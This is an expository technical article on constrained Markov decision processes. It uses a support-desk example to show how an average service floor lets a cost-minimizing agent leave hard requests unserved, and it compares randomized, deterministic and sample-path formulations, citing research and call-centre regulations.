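# Average service floors, randomized policies and the guarantee of help to individuals

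## Service floors and how a decision process expresses them

A service floor is a minimum share of requests that a provider has to meet, such as a rule that a call centre answer 80% of its calls within a minute. Managers and regulators set floors where the provider saves money by doing less. Developers of automated agents can use them for the same reason, because an agent rewarded for low cost will turn people away unless something in its objective prevents it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how to act, a standard way to write a floor is as a constraint on an expected value. Software that sends each query to the cheapest language model, subject to a floor on accuracy, has the same form. But an expected value is an average, and very different ways of treating the people behind the requests can produce the same average.

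Suppose an automated agent handles requests at a support desk. Of every 100 requests, 60 are simple and cost 1 each to serve, 30 are medium and cost 3, and 10 are hard and cost 10. The unit could be dollars or minutes of staff time. Everyone who writes in needs help. The agent can tell the three types apart, and it either serves a request or refuses it at no cost. Serving everyone costs 60 + 90 + 100 = 250 per 100 requests, and the 10 hard requests account for two fifths of that total.

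If the agent is rewarded only for keeping cost low, it does best by refusing all 100 requests, because each one it serves adds at least 1 to the cost and the reward has no term for help. The desk's owner therefore adds a floor that requires the agent to serve at least 80% of requests.

### The decision process in symbols

The usual model here is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which the current state and the action taken determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) gives it as a tuple $(S, A, r, P, \mu)$. For the support desk the parts are these:

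- $S$, the states: the type of the request now in front of the agent (simple, medium or hard).
- $A$, the actions: serve or refuse.
- $r(s,a)$, the reward: −1, −3 or −10 for serving a simple, medium or hard request, and 0 for refusing any of them.
- $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the transition probabilities: the next request is simple with probability 0.6, medium with 0.3 and hard with 0.1, whatever the agent has just done.
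- $\mu$, the starting distribution: the same three probabilities, for the first request.

A policy $\pi$ gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomized policy chooses by chance in at least one state. The probabilities $p_S$, $p_M$ and $p_H$ of serving a simple, a medium and a hard request fully describe a policy for the desk. The policy (0, 0, 0) refuses everyone.

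A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds one or more further totals or averages that the policy must keep above or below set limits. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, use the version that suits a service floor, with a long-run average for the reward and another for the constraint:

$$\max_\pi \; \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge b$$

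For the desk, $c$ is 1 when the agent serves and 0 when it refuses, and $b$ is 0.8. Wei and colleagues keep $r$ and $c$ between 0 and 1. Replacing the desk's reward with 1 minus a tenth of the cost puts it in that range without changing the ranking of policies. Other work often writes the constraint as a ceiling on some cost, which is equivalent here because a floor of 80% on service is a ceiling of 20% on refusals.

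With the desk's numbers the constraint shrinks to one line:

$$0.6\,p_S + 0.3\,p_M + 0.1\,p_H \ge 0.8$$

This is an average floor: a requirement that the expected share of requests served, taken over all requests, be at least a set number.

### What the expectation averages over

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ covers several kinds of averaging at once, and anyone who writes a floor should know which they are.

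The service floor applies to an average over the requests that arrive. Hard requests have a weight of 0.1 in that average because they make up a tenth of the traffic, regardless of how badly the person needs help. The floor restricts $p_H$ only through what $p_H$ contributes to the average.

It also averages over the agent's own random draws. If the agent serves a request with probability 0.8, that request counts as 0.8 of a served request, although the person either gets help or does not. An expected share of 80% also does not guarantee that the agent will serve at least 80 of any particular hundred requests. An agent that serves each request independently with probability 0.8 will serve fewer than 80 in about 44% of sets of 100 requests.

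The long-run average is a limit over an endless run of requests, so no finite stretch affects it. A desk that refused everyone for its first year and served 80% from then on would have a long-run average of exactly 80%. Much of reinforcement learning instead uses discounting, which multiplies what happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1, so that early requests count for more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 161 requests carry just over 80% of the total weight, so an agent that can count requests could serve those, refuse everybody afterwards, and still meet a discounted floor of 80%. Wei and colleagues prefer the long-run average because discounting shrinks future rewards, which they consider undesirable in applications that go on for a long time. That seems right for a support desk, though neither version guarantees a level of service in any given week.

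### The occupancy measure

A CMDP is much easier to solve after a change of variables. The new variable is the occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$, the expected frequency with which a policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. It replaces the probability of taking action $a$ once in state $s$. At the desk, $\rho(s,a)$ is the fraction of all requests that are of type $s$ and receive action $a$, which equals the type's share of requests multiplied by the probability of the action for that type.

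Here are two policies that meet the floor exactly. The even policy serves requests of every type with probability 0.8. The skewed policy serves all medium and hard requests and two thirds of the simple ones.

| Request type | Even policy: serve | Even policy: refuse | Skewed policy: serve | Skewed policy: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0 |
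| Hard | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All requests | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The even policy costs 200 per 100 requests and the skewed policy costs 230, though the floor allows policies that cost less than either. The even policy gives everyone the same chance of help, while the skewed policy gives people with simple requests a two-in-three chance and guarantees help to everyone else. The constraint doesn't distinguish between the two policies because it contains only the total of the "serve" column, which is 0.80 for both.

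The average reward is $\sum \rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the share served is $\sum \rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are weighted sums of the entries in the table, so finding the best policy is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this result to Altman's 1999 work. The entries must be nonnegative and satisfy flow conservation, which means that each state must occur as often as the policy and the transition probabilities lead into it. For the desk, this means that the serve and refuse entries must add up to 0.6 for simple requests, 0.3 for medium and 0.1 for hard.

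*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) converts frequencies back to a policy by setting the probability of an action in a state to its occupancy divided by the sum of the occupancies of all actions there. In the even policy, this is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8 for simple requests. Where the sum is zero, the formula is undefined and the policy may do anything, because the model never reaches that state. At a real desk, a type of request that the model leaves out may still turn up, and the floor then doesn't determine how the agent treats it.

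The number that expresses a service floor also depends on how the discounted occupancy is scaled. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a factor of $1-\gamma$ in its definition, so the entries add up to 1 and, at the desk, equal the long-run frequencies. The linear program in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* omits this factor, so its entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. With that $\gamma$, an 80% floor is written as 80, and a floor of 0.8 would require service to only 0.8% of requests.

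### When a refusal changes later requests

The support desk has no dynamics, because the next request is as likely to be hard after a refusal as after a success. Each request is therefore a separate decision, linked to the others only by the floor. This keeps the arithmetic short, but real desks are rarely so simple. In *Telephone Call Centers*, a review of call-centre research, Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003) explain that some callers who get a busy signal or hang up before anyone answers will call again, as "retrials", and the rest are lost. Callers who did get through may also return if the call did not solve their problem.

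Suppose that after each refusal, half of the people the desk refused try again with the same request. Under the skewed policy, the 60 people with simple requests now make 72 requests, of which the agent serves 48. Including the 30 medium and 10 hard requests, the agent serves 88 of 112 requests, or 78.6%. The policy now misses the floor it met before, although the agent treats each request the same way and 88 of the 100 people eventually get help. Whoever writes a floor has to say whether it applies to requests or to people, because the two shares differ when people return after a refusal.

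Losing customers has the opposite effect. If people with hard requests give up on the desk for good after a refusal, fewer hard requests arrive later, the desk needs fewer resources, and the share served can rise without the agent helping any more people. An agent that optimizes over the long run would gain from this, since refusing a request today would also spare it a request tomorrow. In such a model, the state has to include whatever affects who comes back, and the row totals of the occupancy table depend on the policy rather than being fixed in advance.

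### Four meanings of "80% service"

The desk's owner asked the agent to serve 80% of requests. That phrase could mean any of the following:

- 80% on average: over all requests together, the expected share served is at least 80%.
- 80% for each type: the expected share is at least 80% among simple requests, among medium requests and among hard requests.
- An 80% chance for each request: every single request, whatever the agent knows about it, has a probability of at least 0.8 of service.
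- 80% in each month: in every calendar month, the agent actually serves at least 80% of the requests that came in.

The CMDP above expresses 80% on average.

### Percentage targets in public use

Call centres have long used percentage targets. Gans and colleagues define the "service level" as the fraction of calls that wait less than a target time, typically 20 or 30 seconds, and report that centres usually summarize their data as half-hour averages. They add that upper management commonly decides on the service level and the centre's managers then have to defend their budget, which is close to minimizing cost under a floor. The call counts in standard reports leave out callers who got a busy signal, so a centre could meet its target while many callers never reached the queue.

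San Francisco's 311 line, the city's number for non-emergency services, has a target of this kind. In May 2026, the 311 Customer Service Center's *311 call center metrics* still gave the goal as "80/60", or 80% of calls answered within 60 seconds. The goal is not a legal duty, and it concerns how fast somebody picks up, not whether the caller gets help. The city's dataset, *311 Call Metrics by Month* (2018), has one service level for each month, along with the number of calls answered, the average speed of answer and the share of calls transferred to another agency. Its description lists no breakdown by kind of request, so the figures do not show whether people with some kinds of problem wait longer than others.

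Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), requires providers of basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, along with large companies in other sectors, to answer 95% of the calls they receive, "de media" (on average), in less than three minutes. It sets the same figure for customers who ask to speak to a person. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela*.

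The words "de media" leave some doubt about what the 95% means. The rule could mean that 95% of calls over the year must wait less than three minutes, or that the company must answer 95% of calls and keep their average wait under three minutes, in which case some callers might wait for twenty. Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026) explains that the law does not require companies to answer every call within three minutes, which is true on either reading. Companies measure the result once a year, over the whole national territory or the part of it where they operate, so the total can hide a bad month or a badly served province. The audit rules allow a measurement error of up to 5% of the true value, so a company with a true share of 90.5% could report 95% and stay within the tolerance.

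Other duties in the same law are not stated as percentages. A company may not cut off a caller because the wait is long, and it must resolve every complaint within fifteen working days, unless the rules of its sector set a different deadline.

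## Computing the cheapest policy that meets an average floor

An agent that minimizes cost under the 80% floor will serve all the simple requests, two thirds of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. This costs 120 per 100 requests, less than either the even policy or the skewed one. Serving everyone would cost 250, so the 20 refusals save 130, and 100 of that comes from the 10 hard requests.

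### The linear program

Let $x_S$, $x_M$ and $x_H$ be the "serve" entries of the occupancy table for simple, medium and hard requests, and let $y_S$, $y_M$ and $y_H$ be the "refuse" entries. The cheapest policy solves

$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimize}\quad & x_S + 3x_M + 10x_H \\ \text{subject to}\quad & x_S + y_S = 0.6, \quad x_M + y_M = 0.3, \quad x_H + y_H = 0.1, \\ & x_S + x_M + x_H \ge 0.8, \\ & \text{all six variables} \ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

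Where actions affect which states come next, flow equations replace the three fixed totals. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes on dynamic programming, has the discounted version, with one equation for every state $s$:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,\rho(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)$$

At the desk, where $P(s \mid s',a) = \mu(s)$, this reduces to the fixed totals above. A floor adds one constraint to the program and no new variables, so a constrained problem is only slightly harder to solve than an unconstrained one.

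### Serving the cheapest types first

The desk's program is small enough to solve by hand. Every request served counts equally toward the floor, so the agent should start with the cheapest. The 60 simple requests cost 60 in total and leave the agent 20 requests short of the floor. Serving 20 medium requests at 3 each makes up the difference and costs another 60. The resulting policy is (1, 2/3, 0), with a total cost of 120.

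Every policy that meets the floor, except (1, 2/3, 0), can be made cheaper. If it serves more than 80% of requests, the agent can refuse a few more. If it serves exactly 80% and some of those requests are hard, it must be refusing some simple or medium ones, and serving one of these instead of a hard request saves at least 7. If it serves exactly 80% and no hard requests, but refuses some simple ones, serving a simple request instead of a medium one saves 2. The optimum is therefore unique, and any policy that meets the floor and helps even a few people with hard requests costs more.

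The same procedure gives the cheapest policy for any other floor:

| Floor | Simple | Medium | Hard | Cost per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 70% | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 90 |
| 80% | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 120 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 150 |
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 200 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 250 |

Raising the floor from 80% to 90% costs the owner another 30 per 100 requests, all of it spent on helping people with medium requests. The agent serves no hard requests until the floor exceeds 90%.

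The policy also depends on the mix of requests. If the mix shifted to 70 simple, 20 medium and 10 hard requests, the agent would need only 10 medium requests to reach 80, and the same medium request's chance of service would fall from two thirds to one half. An MDP without constraints has a policy that is optimal for every starting distribution, but a constrained MDP generally does not. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which the best probability changes with the chance of starting in each state.

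### The multiplier as a price for service

A multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the floor with a price. The agent no longer has to serve 80 of every 100 requests, but it earns $\lambda$ for each request above 80 and pays $\lambda$ for each one below. Per 100 requests, it then minimizes

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \text{cost}(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(\text{served}(\pi) - 80\big)$$

Once the price is fixed, nothing links one request to another. The agent serves a type if serving it costs less than $\lambda$ and refuses it if serving costs more:

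| Price | Types the agent serves | Share served |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 0% |
| Between 1 and 3 | Simple | 60% |
| Between 3 and 10 | Simple and medium | 90% |
| Above 10 | All | 100% |

At a price of 3, serving a simple request leaves the agent 2 better off, serving a hard one leaves it 7 worse off, and serving a medium one makes no difference. If the agent refuses all the medium requests, $L$ is 60 + 3 × 20 = 120, and if it serves them all, $L$ is 150 − 3 × 10 = 120. The agent can therefore choose at random whether to serve each medium request without changing $L$, and the floor determines the probability of serving it. The agent would be indifferent about hard requests only at a price of 10.

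The price also gives a short proof that 120 is the minimum cost. At $\lambda = 3$, no policy brings $L$ below 120. A policy that meets the floor serves at least 80 requests, so its cost is at least $L$, and therefore at least 120. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, use this argument for a much wider class of problems. They show that the average of the constrained quantity never rises as the price goes up, so they can search for the lowest price at which the constraint holds.

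The multiplier is the cost of one more unit of service. Raising the floor by one percentage point costs 3 per 100 requests, and lowering it by one point saves the same amount. The multiplier depends only on the costs and the traffic. It is the same for everyone who writes in, and it doesn't measure what help is worth to any of them.

Replacing the constraint with a fixed reward of 3 for each request served does not guarantee that the agent will meet the floor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that, at the right reward, the constrained optimum is one of infinitely many policies that do equally well, and many of the others break the constraint. At the desk, an agent that receives 3 per request does as well by serving 60% as by serving 80%. At 2.99 it would serve 60%, and at 3.01 it would serve 90%. No fixed reward per request makes 80% its only best choice, which is one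 reason training methods keep adjusting that reward.

### Mixing two deterministic policies

Two deterministic policies tie at a price of 3. The first serves only simple requests, which gives a share of 60% at a cost of 60. The second serves simple and medium requests, which gives 90% at a cost of 150. A mixture with weight $w$ on the second policy meets the floor exactly when $60(1-w) + 90w = 80$, so $w = 2/3$. Its cost is one third of 60 plus two thirds of 150, which is again 120.

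The owner can carry out this mixture in several ways. Beutler and Ross have the agent toss a biased coin at every step to decide which of the two policies to follow. In a once-drawn mixture, a single draw at the start selects the policy, and the desk then serves either 60% or 90% of requests for as long as it runs. The agent can also avoid randomizing by repeatedly serving two medium requests and refusing the third. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proves that a round-robin policy of this kind is optimal for a single constraint on a long-run average. All of these arrangements have an expected share of 80% and an expected cost of 120, and none ever serves a hard request, but they can treat a person who writes in twice very differently.

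If refusals affect later traffic, the coin's odds no longer equal the weights of a once-drawn mixture. In the variant where half of the people the desk refuses try again, an agent that serves each medium request with probability 2/3 receives 36 requests from the 30 people with medium requests, and it serves 24 and refuses 12. A once-drawn mixture with the same expected totals must put a weight of 0.8 on always serving medium requests and 0.2 on always refusing them. A desk that always serves them receives 30, so a weight of 24/30 produces 24 successes. A desk that always refuses them receives 60, so a weight of 12/60 produces 12 refusals. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) gives this calculation as a general formula. Beutler and Ross warn in a footnote that it is "tempting-but erroneous" to average the long-run behaviour of two policies using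 the coin's odds.

### Why one floor needs at most one extra action

The agent randomizes for only one type of request, and this does not depend on the desk's particular numbers. A deterministic policy uses one action per state, and with $K$ floors, some optimal policy uses at most $K$ more actions in total.

To prove it, give each floor a slack variable equal to the amount by which the policy exceeds the floor. This turns the floors into equations, and a model with $|S|$ states then has $|S| + K$ equations. (For long-run averages, one flow equation follows from the others, and the requirement that the frequencies add up to 1 takes its place.)

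In any optimal solution, each positive variable has a column of coefficients. If those columns are linearly dependent, the positive variables can be changed together by a small amount, in some direction or its opposite, while keeping every equation true. Neither change can lower the cost, because the solution is optimal, and since cost is linear, it must stay constant in both directions. The frequencies are bounded, so moving far enough in one of the two directions brings some variable to zero. Repeating this step until the columns of the remaining positive variables are linearly independent gives a basic solution with the same cost as the original.

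There cannot be more independent columns than rows, so at most $|S| + K$ variables are positive. Each state that occurs needs at least one action with a positive frequency. If every state occurs, that accounts for $|S|$ of the positive variables and leaves at most $K$ for additional actions. States that never occur don't change the result, because none of the positive variables appear in their equations.

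The desk has three types and one floor, so there are four equations. Its optimal solution has four positive variables: 0.6 for serving simple requests, 0.2 and 0.1 for serving and refusing medium ones, and 0.1 for refusing hard ones. The even policy has six positive variables, so it can't be a basic solution. With 1,000 distinct types and a single floor, some optimal policy would randomize on at most one type and always serve or always refuse each of the other 999. This argument doesn't limit how many of those the agent refuses.

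Versions of this result have been proved under different conditions. Beutler and Ross treat one constraint on a long-run average, with finitely many states and a compact set of actions, which may be infinite. They assume the process can reach one particular state from every other state under any deterministic policy. Their main theorem gives a mixture of two deterministic policies, and a note added in proof strengthens this to a policy that randomizes between two actions in at most one state. Ross allows $K$ long-run average constraints but requires finitely many states and actions. He also assumes the model is unichain, meaning that every deterministic policy leads to a single group of states that the process keeps revisiting. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends his bound to countably many states.

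Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove the bound for discounted totals with countably many states and compact action sets, if some policy satisfies all the constraints. They also construct optimal policies that randomize only during an initial stretch and then follow a fixed deterministic rule. Altman's 1999 book covers finite models, and Routledge's table of contents lists a section called "Number of Randomizations" under both discounted and average cost. Denardo and colleagues add that the optimum in a finite discounted model is a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. The desk's two policies differ only in how they treat medium requests.

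### When the agent needs no coin

A floor of exactly 90% requires no randomization. The agent serves all simple and medium requests and refuses all hard ones, at a total cost of 150. Any price between 3 and 10 leads to this policy. The cheapest policy is also deterministic at a floor of 60%, where the agent serves all simple requests and no others, and at 100%, where it serves every request.

Randomization is also unnecessary when the floor is slack, meaning that the agent would exceed it anyway. This can't happen at the desk as described, because refusing is free. If each refusal instead led to a complaint that cost 4 to handle, the agent would choose to serve simple and medium requests, so a floor of 80% would change nothing and its multiplier would be zero. In the counting argument, the slack variable would take the one place left for an extra action.

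A less obvious case arises when the agent can distinguish a continuum of requests. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study atomless models, meaning that no state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. They prove that, for every policy in a discounted atomless model with bounded rewards, some deterministic policy achieves the same expected totals on every criterion. The one-step version is enough for the desk, because its requests are separate decisions. Feinberg and Piunovskiy credit that version to earlier work by Dvoretzky and colleagues.

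In such a model, a feature of the request can replace the coin. If every request carries a precise time stamp, the agent can serve a medium request when it arrives in the first two thirds of a second and refuse it otherwise. This policy is deterministic, serves two thirds of the medium requests and costs 120. An agent that reads free text has many similar features to use, since almost no two messages are identical. It would pass a test of whether it gives the same answer to the same input, even though it was refusing people because of when they wrote or how they phrased the problem.

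Features related to cost are more useful to the agent because they let it save money by choosing more precisely whom to refuse. Suppose it could estimate the cost of each medium request, and those costs were spread evenly between 2 and 4. It would serve the cheapest two thirds, those costing up to about 3.33, and the total cost would fall from 120 to about 113.

Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, use the result to show that constrained atomless problems have deterministic optimal policies, under general conditions that ensure a solution exists. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, give two new proofs for more general state spaces. They also show that in an atomless model, the extreme points, or corners, of the set of occupancy measures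 that satisfy the constraints all come from deterministic policies. At the three-type desk, by contrast, the floor cuts through the set of occupancy measures and creates new corners, and the cheapest policy is at one of them.

### Forbidding randomization

Many people would object to a help desk that decides by lot. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability as reasons to avoid chance in decisions about customers, and adds that controlled pseudorandom numbers help only with reproducibility. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. These are sensible reasons for wanting a deterministic policy. The owner might also hope that such a policy would protect people with hard requests, and with three types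 it is easy to check all eight possibilities:

| Types the agent serves | Share served | Cost per 100 requests | Meets the 80% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | No |
| Hard | 10% | 100 | No |
| Medium | 30% | 90 | No |
| Medium and hard | 40% | 190 | No |
| Simple | 60% | 60 | No |
| Simple and hard | 70% | 160 | No |
| Simple and medium | 90% | 150 | Yes |
| All | 100% | 250 | Yes |

The cheapest deterministic policy that meets the floor costs 150, which is 30 more than the cheapest policy when randomization is allowed. The deterministic policy guarantees help to everyone with a medium request. The agent never serves hard requests, with or without randomization, because the floor counts them together with cheaper ones.

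With other numbers, a deterministic agent might serve hard requests and refuse all medium ones. If hard requests cost 8 each and the floor were 70%, serving simple and hard requests would meet the floor at a cost of 140, compared with 150 for simple and medium requests. The agent would choose hard requests over medium ones only because the shares of simple and hard requests fit that floor exactly, so this result can't be relied on to protect anyone.

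A ban on randomization also has to specify what the agent may remember. Under such a ban, a policy that depends only on the current request can't serve two of every three medium requests, but one that keeps a count can. Ross's round-robin policy meets the floor without randomizing and brings the cost back to 120.

Some developers might instead train a randomized policy and switch off the randomness at deployment. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses this step under assumptions that the objectives vary regularly with the policy's parameters. At the desk, however, always taking the likelier action changes the results abruptly. Under the 80% floor, the probability of serving a medium request rises from 2/3 to 1, so the desk serves 90% of requests and pays 150. Under a 70% floor, the optimal probability of 1/3 falls to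 0, so the desk serves only 60% and misses its floor.

### How hard it is to find the best deterministic policy

A desk with 30 types has more than a billion deterministic policies of the kind in the table. Choosing the cheapest one that meets the floor is a form of the knapsack problem, which here means selecting whole items to reach a required total at the lowest cost. Serving the cheapest types first solves the problem when the agent may serve a fraction of a type, but it can fail when the agent must serve all of a type or none of it. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast exact method for every instance would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Standard methods handle knapsack problems of moderate size well, so the owner of an ordinary desk need not worry about this.

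Models with dynamics add another source of difficulty. Feinberg (2000) showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding an optimal deterministic policy for a constrained discounted problem is NP-hard, because the problem includes finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a version of the construction. The agent moves along the links of a network with $N$ points and earns 1 each time it leaves the starting point. A deterministic policy has a discounted total of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if it returns to the start every $N$ steps, which requires it to visit all the other points on the way. An upper and a lower bound force the total to equal that number, so even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.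 Finding a deterministic policy that meets a single floor is easy, because the agent can ignore cost and maximize service, and an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that does so.

Stricter constraints can remove any benefit from randomization without making the problem easier. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits that must hold at every step of every possible run. They show that under these limits a deterministic policy can always do as well as a randomized one, but that the problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions.

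Approximating the optimum is easier. For one constraint on an expected total, McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint and comes as close to the optimum as the user asks, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the required precision. It adds to each state a "value demand", the reward the agent still has to collect from there. When the agent acts, it also sets the demands for all possible next states. Choosing these demands is a knapsack problem, which the algorithm approximates by considering the next states one at a time and rounding. Its deterministic policies may depend on the whole history, so they include rotations like the one that serves two medium requests in three.

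*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the approach to any constant number of constraints, including mixtures of different kinds. The algorithm's policy is at least as good as the best one that satisfies the constraints, but it may exceed each limit by a small amount $\epsilon$. Over 100 requests, the desk's floor is a limit of 20 expected refusals, so the algorithm could return a policy with up to $20 + \epsilon$ expected refusals. An owner who cannot accept any shortfall would have to set the limit slightly lower. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of constraints, but its exponent grows with that number. McMahan also proves that if the number of constraints grows as a power of the problem's size, finding a policy that even approximately satisfies them all is NP-hard.

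## What each requester gets from a policy that meets the floor

The cheapest policy that meets the 80% floor always helps people with simple requests, helps people with medium requests with probability 2/3, and never helps people with hard requests, however often they write in. A person's chance of getting help is 80% only while nobody knows what kind of request they will make: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8.

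The even policy, which uses the same coin for everyone, makes 80% true of each request. Per 100 requests, the two policies compare as follows:

| Request type | Cheapest: chance of help | Cheapest: refusals | Cheapest: spending | Even: chance of help | Even: refusals | Even: spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0.8 | 12 | 48 |
| Medium | 2/3 | 10 | 60 | 0.8 | 6 | 72 |
| Hard | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 80 |
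| All | 0.8 | 20 | 120 | 0.8 | 20 | 200 |

Both policies refuse 20 requests. Switching from the cheapest policy to the even one would help eight more people with hard requests and four more with medium ones, but twelve people with simple requests, which cost only 1 each, would lose help. The switch would also cost the owner 80 more.

These chances apply to each request, and one person may make many requests. Someone whose problems come in the same mix as the desk's traffic gets help with eight in ten of them over the long run, though never with a hard one. Someone whose equipment or circumstances make every problem hard never gets help. How much an average floor helps a person depends a good deal on whether their type of request changes over time.

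### Three ways to carry out a two-in-three chance

The linear program gives 2/3 as the probability of serving a medium request but does not specify when the agent makes the random draw. The agent could draw separately for each request. It could draw once for each person and store the result, so that the person always gets the same answer to a medium request. Or it could use the once-drawn mixture, where one draw at launch decides whether the desk serves all medium requests or none.

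| | Fresh draw per request | Stored draw per person | Once-drawn mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes in three medium requests from one person | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that all three fail | 1/27 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that all three succeed | 8/27 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that two people with one medium request each both fail | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Long-run share of all requests served | 80% | 80%, if new people keep arriving | 60% or 90% |

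The three methods are the same for someone who writes in only once, but differences appear when a person returns or when an observer compares people.

With fresh draws, each attempt fails with probability 1/3 regardless of what happened before, so three attempts all fail with probability 1/27, or a little under 4%. Requesters who keep trying are therefore more likely to get help. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes the same effect in a lending rule that approves applicants above an upper credit score, rejects those below a lower one, and flips a coin for those in between. An applicant in the middle band can keep asking the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. If everyone in the band does this, the bank in effect has one threshold, the lower one.

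At the desk, a person who keeps trying needs 1.5 attempts on average to get help with a medium request. If all 30 people with medium requests persisted, the agent would eventually help them all, at a total cost of 150 per 100 people, the same as under the deterministic policy that serves all simple and medium requests. Randomizing therefore saves the owner up to 30, depending on how many people give up after a refusal.

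Asking again gives no advantage if the agent saves the result of the first draw, or calculates it from an account number so that it always comes out the same. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) gives two reasons for wanting this consistency in classifiers that decide by chance: repeated attempts will eventually defeat a classifier that lacks it, and it seems unfair for one individual to get different answers on different occasions. But consistency for each person can increase the differences between people. The paper reports that an earlier method for removing the randomness typically gave similar individuals very different predictions. At the desk, two customers with the same medium problem and neighbouring account numbers could get opposite answers for as long as they remain customers. About a third of people would never get help with any medium request, and they couldn't tell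 a bad draw from a rule against them.

The once-drawn mixture gives an individual the same odds as a stored draw, but everyone shares the result. There is a 1/3 chance that the whole deployment serves only 60% of requests, leaving all 30 people with medium requests without help. Otherwise it serves 90%. A single desk therefore never serves 80%, but a company that ran 300 desks, with a separate draw for each, could expect about 200 to serve 90% and 100 to serve 60%, so its overall share would be close to 80%.

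In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz point out that their optimal policies need no more random draws over a whole run than there are constraints, whereas a randomized policy that depends only on the current state may need infinitely many. They call this a "pleasing aesthetic property", but it is a disadvantage for the people at the desk, because more depends on each draw when the agent makes fewer of them.

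### Expected and sample-path constraints

A floor on the expected share accepts all three methods, because their expected totals are the same. An owner who wants to rule out the once-drawn mixture needs a constraint on what happens in each run. A sample path is one complete history of the process, and a sample-path constraint requires the long-run average along that history to meet the limit with probability one. For the desk it reads

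$$\Pr_\pi\left(\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t) \,\ge\, 0.8\right) = 1$$

The limit inferior applies even to histories in which the running average never converges, and it requires the average's low points to be at least 80% in the limit. Fresh draws meet this floor because the average of many independent draws converges to its expected value. The once-drawn mixture violates it with probability 1/3.

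The stronger constraint doesn't raise the minimum cost at the desk. Every policy that satisfies it also has an expected long-run share of at least 80%, so none can cost less than 120, and the policy with fresh draws costs exactly 120. A sample-path constraint of this kind protects the desk's customers as a group against an unlucky deployment, but the hard requests still get no service because the average runs over all the requests in the history.

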